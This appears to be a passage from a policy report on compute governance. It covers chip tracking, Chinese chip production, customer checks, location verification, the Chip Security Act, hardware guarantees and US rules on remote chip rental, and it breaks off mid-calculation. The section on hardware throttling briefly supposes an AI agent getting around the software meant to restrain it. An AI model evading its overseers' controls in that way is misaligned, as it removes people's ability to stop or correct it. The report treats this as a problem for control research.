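Epoch AI gets the 46% by comparing the chips it has located with the chips it thinks companies have sold. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in a similar way, but much more precisely. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would be less than half a percent of the computing power that Nvidia alone is likely to ship in 2026, so nobody could find it by comparing the two totals. The evidence supports the claim that the very largest sites are visible, but not the broader claim that AI computing is visible.

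### More sites need not mean more owners

Satellite tracking should get harder if developers spread their training over many smaller sites. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of Sastry's co-authors, think people exaggerate this danger. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even by combining several sites. A government could monitor those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Cloud providers could also share their records to catch someone who splits a job between them.

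A secret network would also be expensive. Each site would still be large, and the owner would need to lay a lot of fibre-optic cable between the sites, which is construction work that would be easy to notice.

Ownership has become more concentrated since 2024, which supports Heim and Pilz. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If one of them spread a gigawatt of chips over twenty 50-megawatt sites, every site would fall below the size at which Epoch AI normally tracks American data centres, but the company would still have bought a gigawatt of chips from a handful of suppliers.

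This reply works best for companies that buy openly in a country whose government can ask for their records. It is much less reassuring about a state that wants to hide its project from other states, especially if it can make the chips at home. The Transformer article also reports the technical reservation that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task, needs less frequent communication between chips than the first stage of training. If reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of training, developers may not need such large buildings or so much cable. They would still need to buy the chips, so this would weaken the argument about purchases less than the one about construction.

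### China's 41% and Huawei's 4%

The growth of China's own chip industry seems to fit the defenders' case worst. Chinese makers had 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. They delivered 1.65 million of about 4 million chips, including 812,000 from Huawei. Nvidia still had 55%, but it says it had 95% before the sanctions.

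It sounds odd that an industry with 41% of such a large market should contain a leading company with less than 4% of Nvidia's output. But the 41% counts chips as if they were all alike, and only those sold in China. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show how much the difference between chips matters:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
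| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 15% |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 3.8% |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much arithmetic. Even if all 1.65 million of the Chinese industry's chips in 2025 had been as good as the 910C, Huawei's best that year, they would have equalled only about 1.25 million H100s, or about half a million of Nvidia's B300s. Nvidia sold an estimated 4.5 million AI chips of various kinds worldwide that year. It would be a mistake to divide IDC's figures by Epoch AI's, or the reverse, because IDC probably counts some weaker cards that Epoch AI leaves out. Otherwise, the figures would imply that nearly half of Nvidia's output went to China.

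China is also a smaller part of the world market than its prominence in AI might suggest. Since 2022, only about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up there, counting the chips it makes itself.

Chinese chipmakers' market share can rise without any new production. If Nvidia had sold nothing in China in 2025 and everyone else had sold the same amount, Chinese makers would have had 92% of the market. Something like this may be happening in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia now describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. A high domestic share is therefore a poor measure of whether the controls have failed, because a ban that kept out all foreign chips would produce a domestic share of 100%.

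The Chinese chips also depended on foreign parts. When analysts took apart a 910C, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC had made more than two million dies that reached Huawei through shell companies, despite the controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind that Chinese factories can supply, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

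### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Critics argue that the controls push China to replace American chips sooner, leaving the United States with less control in the end. The controls could plausibly speed up replacement because Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's work, and in doing so they find software faults that Huawei can then fix. Huawei also gains revenue and learns what developers need from the next chip. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes one example, a site of about a gigawatt that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly plans and that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

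China's shift to domestic chips has been slow so far. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete the run even with help from engineers Huawei sent. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, agrees that Chinese companies have adapted to the shortage, but reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

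It is also hard to say how much of the substitution the controls caused, because no one can observe what China would have done without them. China's 2017 AI plan had already named hardware as a weakness, five years before the main controls. Beijing has also kept pushing for substitution when Washington relaxed the controls. The United States now allows some sales of the H200 on terms that confine the chips to China, but Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, so a company that obeyed both could not use the chips anywhere. Critics can reply that Beijing wants independence so badly because the controls showed how exposed it was.

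Keeping Nvidia's finished chips out of China gives Huawei more customers, but the controls on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. As long as Huawei is short of memory, extra demand brings in money and experience but few extra chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay, and the memory shortage supports that view. It also means the case for the controls depends heavily on the equipment and memory rules, and would weaken quickly if the restricted goods got through.

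Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease, though with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output would still be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Even smuggling in ten times as much memory as China could supply itself, which Epoch AI calls implausible, would raise this only to about 11%. After that, the weakness of Huawei's chips would limit it more than their number. But the US government could not order any company in a wholly Chinese supply chain to refuse a sale. Sastry and colleagues list such "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance. The Chinese government could still inspect or close factories and data centres, so physical control would survive in China, but the United States would no longer have a part in it.

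The controls could keep China far behind in total computing power without preventing one favoured company from training a very large model. Huawei's output for 2026 would equal about three quarters of Colossus 2 if it were all in one place, although in practice dozens of Chinese developers compete for such chips and use many of them to run models rather than train them. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but more than ten times what Colossus 2 has now.

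## The case that control moves to owners, customers and the chips themselves

People who hold the third view accept much of what the other two camps say, including that a hall of general-purpose chips does not show what the chips are doing, and that the chips are still scarce and come from a few factories. They conclude that oversight should rely less on the building and more on something that still gives authorities useful information when the work moves. Governments already do this with cars, which can also go anywhere, by registering the owner, licensing the driver and putting a plate on the vehicle. For AI, the equivalents would be a registry of who owns each chip, a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers, and functions built into the chip.

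In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine all of these in a plan for a "Compute Pause Button", which would let governments halt training runs above a set size. They argue that each rule needs somebody to write it, somebody to enforce it and somebody to check afterwards whether people complied. Many of the mechanisms below clearly assign only one or two of these jobs.

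### A registry of chips

In the registry that Ansari describes, every advanced chip has a unique identifier and a record that runs from fabrication through deployment to destruction. Each sale would add an entry for the new owner. An inspector could visit a data centre and check the chips there against the registry. If the registry listed 10,000 chips and the inspector found 9,200, the registered owner would have to explain the other 800. The registry would not show where the missing chips had gone or what the rest had been computing.

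Unlike smuggled uranium, a smuggled chip emits nothing that a border detector could pick up, so a chip registry would depend more on honest entries and site inspections than nuclear accounting does.

A chip registry would at least have few starting points, since fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, according to Ansari. Nvidia already fuses cryptographic keys into each H100 during manufacture, and these could serve as the identifiers. Ansari rates registries as feasible in the near term. Analysts can already search customs data for countries that seem to be re-exporting chips, but this method tracks trade flows, not individual chips.

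A full registry is still a proposal. The closest provision in US legislation is a clause in the Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, that would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman (2026), who wants a stricter law, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the clause is optional. The clause also covers only exports, not chips that stay in the United States. Sastry and colleagues warn that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a registry.

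### Knowing the customer

Knowing who owns the chips is not much help when the owner rents them out. Banks have to establish who their customers are, and cloud providers could do the same before renting out large amounts of computing power. Under the proposals Ansari reviews, the provider would check the customer's identity, who ultimately owns the company, who runs it and what it wants the computing for.

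Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, want providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, so a provider that set its warning at half that threshold would start asking questions at 14 million. Real runs need more hours because chips run below peak speed, so the warning would come early.

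Such a total and the identity check show how much somebody has computed and who they claim to be, but not what they computed. A customer can also spread the work over several providers, as in the compute structuring that Seferis and Fist try to detect, and a company with its own chips has no provider to question it.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes a disagreement about this trade-off in a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Some members argued that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, a regulator might have to set the threshold ten times lower to catch it. Providers would then have to compare payment details, timing and identities across many accounts, most of them belonging to legitimate researchers and companies. Other members replied that ordinary work uses orders of magnitude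 less computing than frontier training, so even a lower threshold could leave most users unaffected. That reply seems right for a threshold near 10^25 operations, but it gets weaker as the threshold falls further.

Governments have begun to introduce customer checks. An executive order of October 2023 called for US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. US licences for selling H200 chips to China, offered since January 2026, require the seller to identify downstream users, including those who use the chips remotely. The House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act that would put cloud services clearly under export control law. The Commerce Department issued a rule on large compute rentals in November 2026.

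Requiring a customer's name is easier than confirming it. Tang and Tran consider end use inside China very difficult to verify, because shell companies can hide the real user and US officials have little power there. For data centres in other countries, their working group thought it "quite doable" to make chip exports conditional on measures such as screening users and keeping auditable records. Customer checks therefore still depend on location, because someone must have authority over the provider.

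Ansari suggests copying the Financial Action Task Force, whose member states adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. This would not require a treaty, but a provider in a country that did not join could still take customers that other providers refused.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

Location verification checks the chip itself. A trusted server at a known position sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the answer beforehand. The server measures how long the exchange took.

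Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is within 100 km of the server.

The chip may be much nearer than the maximum distance the server calculates, because cables take detours, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose the chip is 30 km away. The signal's round trip takes 0.3 milliseconds and other delays add 0.7, so the server calculates that the chip is within 100 km, which is correct but imprecise. If the other delays came to 4.7 milliseconds, the server would place the chip within 500 km, which would also be correct. Extra delay can only increase the calculated maximum. A chip 1,000 km away needs at least ten milliseconds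 for the round trip over fibre, and answering slowly can't make it appear closer.

A fast answer is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the connection is poor. Using several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be inside every server's circle. Radio links carry signals at almost the full speed of light, so a cautious checker would allow for them by using 150 km per millisecond of round trip instead of 100.

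The precision needed to verify a chip's location depends on geography. Hainan, the Chinese province closest to Singapore, is more than 1,900 km away. At the speed of light, a chip there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 12 milliseconds, so a chip in Singapore can easily reply fast enough to prove it is there. Verification is harder in northern Vietnam because it borders China. Tang and Tran report that early prototypes locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which their working group called "coarse but useful". Near a border, an error of that size could make a diverted chip look legitimate or a legitimate one look diverted.

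The group saw the location signal mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate. An agency that cannot visit every data centre could begin with chips that stop responding or turn up in an unexpected country. A missing response is not proof of wrongdoing, because chips also fail and networks go down. The result is also only as reliable as the protection of the secret key, and it does not identify the user, so a chip in Malaysia passes the test regardless of who is renting it.

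Cost doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Ansari rates the software version as near-term but says a version with strong protection against tampering needs research.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers track their chips' performance across data centres, which could indicate the country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia would not say at the time whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Tang and Tran report that Nvidia stresses its location software cannot switch a chip off, and that as of February 2026 the location feature appeared to work only on Blackwell-class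 chips.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made its free Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia also created a post for a compliance chief, who will report to Jensen Huang and the board.

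EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the location-tracking system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The system uses server readings and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. A hundred thousand is less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, so coverage would have to grow a great deal before anyone could infer much about the whole market from a missing signal.

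Nvidia writes this rule, checks compliance with it and profits from the sales. The timing suggests that it may not have acted entirely on its own initiative, since within days Huang was answering questions in Congress about smuggled chips. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Huang conceded some Nvidia chips had ended up in China and said the company had not known. If that is accurate, Nvidia's sales records were not enough to track its chips, which supports the case for checking them after delivery.

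### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on chips after delivery. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill that lawmakers introduced that May dropped the block on unlicensed chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft excludes consumer hardware, avoids mandatory kill switches, and postpones more invasive measures such as throttling until after a study.

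The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The text that Rehman quotes would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip had been illegally diverted. Another rule would require reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism could not confirm this or there was evidence of tampering.

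The Act would not necessarily require a location signal. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives, and Commerce would choose among them. Rehman points out that the "periodic" audits in the text need not be unannounced, so a site could prepare for them. If Commerce required only company attestations, the law would add little to the paperwork exporters already file.

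It would also be slow. The original version gave Commerce 180 days for the basic requirement. The revised one allows a year for that, two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and two more to require them. If Congress passed it in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, and Commerce could decide not to require them.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last needed to attach the measures. The Act was not yet law on 4 December,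 but its chances look good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Industry's main public objection is that the technology is unproven. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that in technical discussions with him, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s. Trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before any law requires it, which the fund considers a catch-22 because only a global deployment could provide that validation.

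Nvidia's decision to require its own tool has weakened the claim that the method is infeasible, but has not settled how well it works when the data centre's operator is dishonest. The cost to the government would be small, at about $12 million up to 2031 according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

### How ready are the other mechanisms?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip that help someone check or restrict how the chip is used after it is sold. Location verification is among the simplest. Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, covers 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, including several that need no change to the chip. It sorts them by whether they monitor computing, verify a claim about it or enforce a rule, and rates how ready they are. Some appear more than once because one version is easier to build than another.

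| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable: prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, customs data | Physical inspection | Closing cloud accounts, export controls |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registries, location by software | Reports from existing security features on chips | Fuller controls on chip factories and their suppliers |
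| Requires research and development: plausible, but no working prototype | Counters of operations on the chip | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Off-switches, remote disabling |
| Speculative: concept only | None | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Limits on connections between chips, built into the chip |

The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would most need are mainly in the lower half. A national regulator can manage with much of the upper half because it can demand records and send inspectors.

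These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and some look conservative. Location software seems to belong in the top row by Ansari's definition, since prototypes exist and Nvidia now requires its customers to use such a product. The ratings in the lower half are harder to dispute, because nobody has built and attacked those devices in public.

The bigger worry is that these mechanisms could become widespread only around the time the United States and its allies lose their hold on advanced chipmaking, and with it the power to require them. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop functions such as counters, and that chips containing them would take another four years to spread widely. If work had started in April 2026, the chips would be widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari's scenarios for when the United States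 and its allies lose their hold run from about 2032 to 2036.

### A second processor to watch the first

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor. It could count operations and keep a mathematical fingerprint of the training data, so a developer could prove, without handing over the model, that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations, for example. If somebody broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

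This proposal comes closest to solving the problem of general-purpose hardware directly. The chip could still do any kind of work, but it would keep a trustworthy record of what it had done. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, though they concede that early ones may have to compromise on security. They have not determined how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

A rival government would also have to believe the record. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how that might happen in *Part III* of a series for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Countries could jointly review an existing design or create a new one. They could also each contribute a processor to a device that locks whenever the two processors disagree, so that neither side has to trust the other's part. Suspicion is reasonable because people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency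 planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

Someone would also have to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one finished device in a thousand. The chance of catching at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share sampled and n is the number of compromised devices. At that rate, the chance is over 99.99% if ten thousand devices are compromised, 63% if a thousand are, and only 1% if ten are. Sampling would therefore work well against someone trying to equip a whole secret cluster, but badly against someone trying to steal one model, since Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device might be enough for that.

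### Slowing AI without stopping the chip

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose a narrower approach, aimed less at smugglers than at an AI agent that gets around the software meant to restrain it. Switching off the whole chip would stop the agent, but also everything else on the machine. They instead designed four controls that restrict the chip's access to its own memory, and tested them on a simulated A100.

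A language model first reads the prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece, and these two stages strain the memory differently. The table gives the speed lost when a control leaves an eighth of the normal resource, or makes the delay eight times as long:

| Control | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shared cache (fast memory on the chip) | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching that cache | 3% | 80% |
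| Rate at which the cache replies | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

An operator would need at least two controls to slow both stages severely. Each control adds at most about 10,700 one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a chip with billions of transistors. The controls that slow prompt reading take full effect within about 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed they take about 57 microseconds.

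Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics work. The controls slowed these far less, except for a physics simulation that also relies heavily on memory inside the cores. Turning off some of the cores slowed nearly everything. If the result holds on real chips, it would partly answer the complaint that hardware controls are too broad, because a government could restrict language models on a general-purpose chip and mostly spare other work.

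That is still very uncertain. The tests covered running models but not training them, and the six programs were standard samples. The design also assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, and it does not specify who would trigger the slowdown or on what evidence. An 80% cut in speed makes a job take five times as long, which gives people time to investigate but does not stop the job.

### Objections and replies

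Any function that reports on a chip or restricts it might contain a flaw that an attacker could use. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors, has had a series of serious weaknesses. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the draft forbids features that weaken cybersecurity and requires the Commerce Department to check for exploitable flaws. This reply is more convincing for location verification than for an off-switch. To help verify its location, a chip can sign a random number without accepting any command that changes how it works. An off-switch has to accept such a command, so a thief or hostile government that gained control of it could shut down many machines.

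No protection will withstand every attacker who has the chip in a laboratory, but Ansari argues that it doesn't have to. Most companies that want to avoid a rule will give up if evasion costs more than compliance. A state could defeat the protection on a few chips, but repeating that work on thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find the damage. The more serious danger is that a state introduces a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

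The privacy objection varies in the same way. A signal that shows a chip is in Malaysia reveals little about anyone, while comparing accounts across cloud providers reveals much more, mostly about lawful users. Tang and Tran's working group was therefore more cautious about monitoring workloads than about checking location.

Foreign buyers may also reject chips that report to an American company or that Washington could disable. Ansari regards this as the main obstacle to remote disabling, which gives one state power over everyone else's computers. Tang and Tran warn that each layer of monitoring can push customers towards their own suppliers and so shorten the period in which the United States has any influence. For now, most buyers have nowhere else to go because Huawei can make so few chips, but this constraint weakens as Chinese production grows. Sharing the power to disable chips among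 several governments might reassure buyers, but nobody has worked out in detail how to do this.

Nobody can add a guarantee processor to an H100 that has already been sold. Software controls can work on some older chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install them. Aarne and Petrie propose putting the old chips in a registry and watching for large stockpiles. Old chips will also soon be a small part of total computing power, though still more than enough for one secret project. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will add about five times as much computing power in 2026 alone as all the Hopper chips it had sold outside China by October 2025. This growth also makes delay more harmful, because every year without built-in functions adds a much larger stock of chips that lack them.

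### The facts in dispute

The three views predict different things, and evidence could decide between them on several points:

- **Do customer checks find the real user?** Control can move to cloud providers only if they can see through intermediaries and a government can compel them to act on what they find.
- **How many controlled chips have reached China, and why?** Large losses despite determined enforcement would support the view that physical control is weakening. Large losses under weak enforcement would say much less about the technology.
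- **Does training a leading model still require one owner with a great many chips?** If strangers can pool scattered hardware and keep up with the largest companies, both the defenders of physical control and the advocates of registries lose their main target.
- **How much ability can people get without the chips?** Copied models and cheaper training matter little to physical control if they stay well behind the leaders, and a great deal if they catch up quickly or if older abilities are already dangerous.
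- **Which will come first, widespread chips with built-in checks or a large supply of advanced chips from makers that can ignore American rules?** The third view needs the checks to come first.

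## Renting controlled chips across borders

A company in Beijing can train a model on an H100 in Johor, in southern Malaysia, while the chip stays exactly where its exporter said it would go. Only data, instructions and results cross the border. An inspector would find the chip in its rack, and location verification would confirm that it was in Malaysia. Unlike smuggling, renting out the chip creates no discrepancy in anyone's records of where it is. Rental therefore most directly tests whether an authority that controls where a chip goes also controls who can use it.

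Tang and Tran call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. Several firms can stand between the chip and its user. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese internet company Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. An exporter that checked only who owned the data centre would not have learned that Alibaba was using the chips.

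### Why renting did not count as exporting

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through a grid or cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains the position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export takes place only if a machine, software or controlled technical knowledge leaves the country. A customer who runs a program on an American server has not received an export if they don't download the program or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

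BIS took this position thirteen years before it restricted AI chips for China. Under it, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s after October 2022 could lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia. Even if the controls stopped every prohibited shipment, the company could still get the computing power they were meant to deny it.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would affect far more companies than the chipmakers. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) tells cloud providers and data-centre operators to expect more checks on customers and more paperwork for each transaction. The Senate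 version has sponsors from both parties, but *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), still listed the bill as upcoming legislation on 4 December.

### The emails in Dublin

US law had already failed once to reach data stored abroad, in a dispute over email. In December 2013, a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft account in a drug investigation. Microsoft kept the emails on a server in Dublin because it stored mail near the country each user gave when signing up. It handed over the account records it held in the United States but withheld the emails, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to a server in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve them from the United States. In July 2016, a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft because the 1986 law behind the warrant did not apply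 abroad.

In March 2018, while *United States v. Microsoft* was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant, and in April the Court declared the case moot. The server was still in Dublin, but Microsoft's duty to produce the data now depended on whether Microsoft controlled it.

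The CLOUD Act is a good precedent for the view that governments can shift control from places to providers, but Congress had an easier problem than BIS has with chips. Microsoft is an American company, so a US court could punish it for refusing, while many of the data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies belong to foreign firms. Microsoft also had the emails and could copy them, whereas a cloud provider may not know what its customer is computing. The CLOUD Act requires providers to give investigators data, but the chip controls are meant to deny customers computing power, and a provider that is losing a large customer has more reason to resist.

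Location still matters somewhat, even for email, because the Act lets a provider contest some orders that would make it break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. A Malaysian cloud company faces a similar conflict if the US government tells it to drop a customer whom Malaysian law allows it to serve.

### How much computing power China rents

The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count all the AI computing power that Chinese companies can use, including chips outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources, in H100-equivalents:

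| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Remote use is the largest of the four, at about 36% of the total. It exceeds the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026, and is a little less than the computing power of Colossus 2. If the estimate is roughly right, rental was supplying more computing power for Chinese AI than smuggling, which has received much more attention.

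ChinaTalk calls this number "the mother of all uncertainties". It began with known projects, above all a cluster in Johor that involves the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It added projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and then data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, using tender documents and press reports. For most of these, it had only a range of sizes. A computer simulation repeatedly picked a value from each range and added them up, which produced a spread of possible totals. The simulation also multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals, so the estimate depends on a multiplier that is necessarily a guess.

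A companion article by Nick Corvino started from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This makes the total more believable, but it is little help in dividing the total between sources, because a model needs the same computation on a smuggled chip as on a rented one. ChinaTalk places about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, or 9% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the world. This is close to Epoch AI's own figure of about 10%, but ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI, so the two figures are not fully independent. Including remotely used chips raises China's share to about 14%.

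The range for the total is probably too wide. Its low end is almost exactly the sum of the four low figures, and its high end is almost exactly the sum of the four high ones. If the errors are independent, all four are very unlikely to be at the same extreme.

Latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances, doesn't seem to stop Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk thinks it probably does. The chips in a training cluster have to exchange data with one another very quickly, but the person who started the job can be on another continent. A reader suggests in a comment under the article that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle, which is more plausible.

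### What the November 2026 rule controls

BIS released its rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and that it would align remote access more closely with the controls on physical shipment. According to the text quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

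The licence requirement still applies to the movement of the chip, although some news summaries describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley notes that BIS narrowed its 2009 position without entirely abandoning it. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer a controlled chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.

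According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement also applies to later resale and changes of use, so a data centre that buys chips for Malaysian customers needs a licence to rent them to Chinese customers a year later. Many US export rules exempt foreign products with only a little American content. BIS removed that exemption here, so a covered American item remains controlled even inside a foreign-made machine.

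Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat is only as strong as the data centre's need for more American chips. An operator that doesn't plan to buy more could run its existing chips until they wear out, though it would soon fall behind competitors with newer hardware. BIS is therefore using its control over future shipments to influence rentals it cannot physically stop.

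The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

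One large gap is in the United States itself, where, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres and use them from abroad. Export law covers chips that leave the country or change hands in another one, so it doesn't cover a chip shipped from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Ohio. The Remote Access Security Act would address this more directly. Tang and Tran describe its purpose as bringing some foreign use of computers in the United States under export control.

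### Where the threshold falls

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

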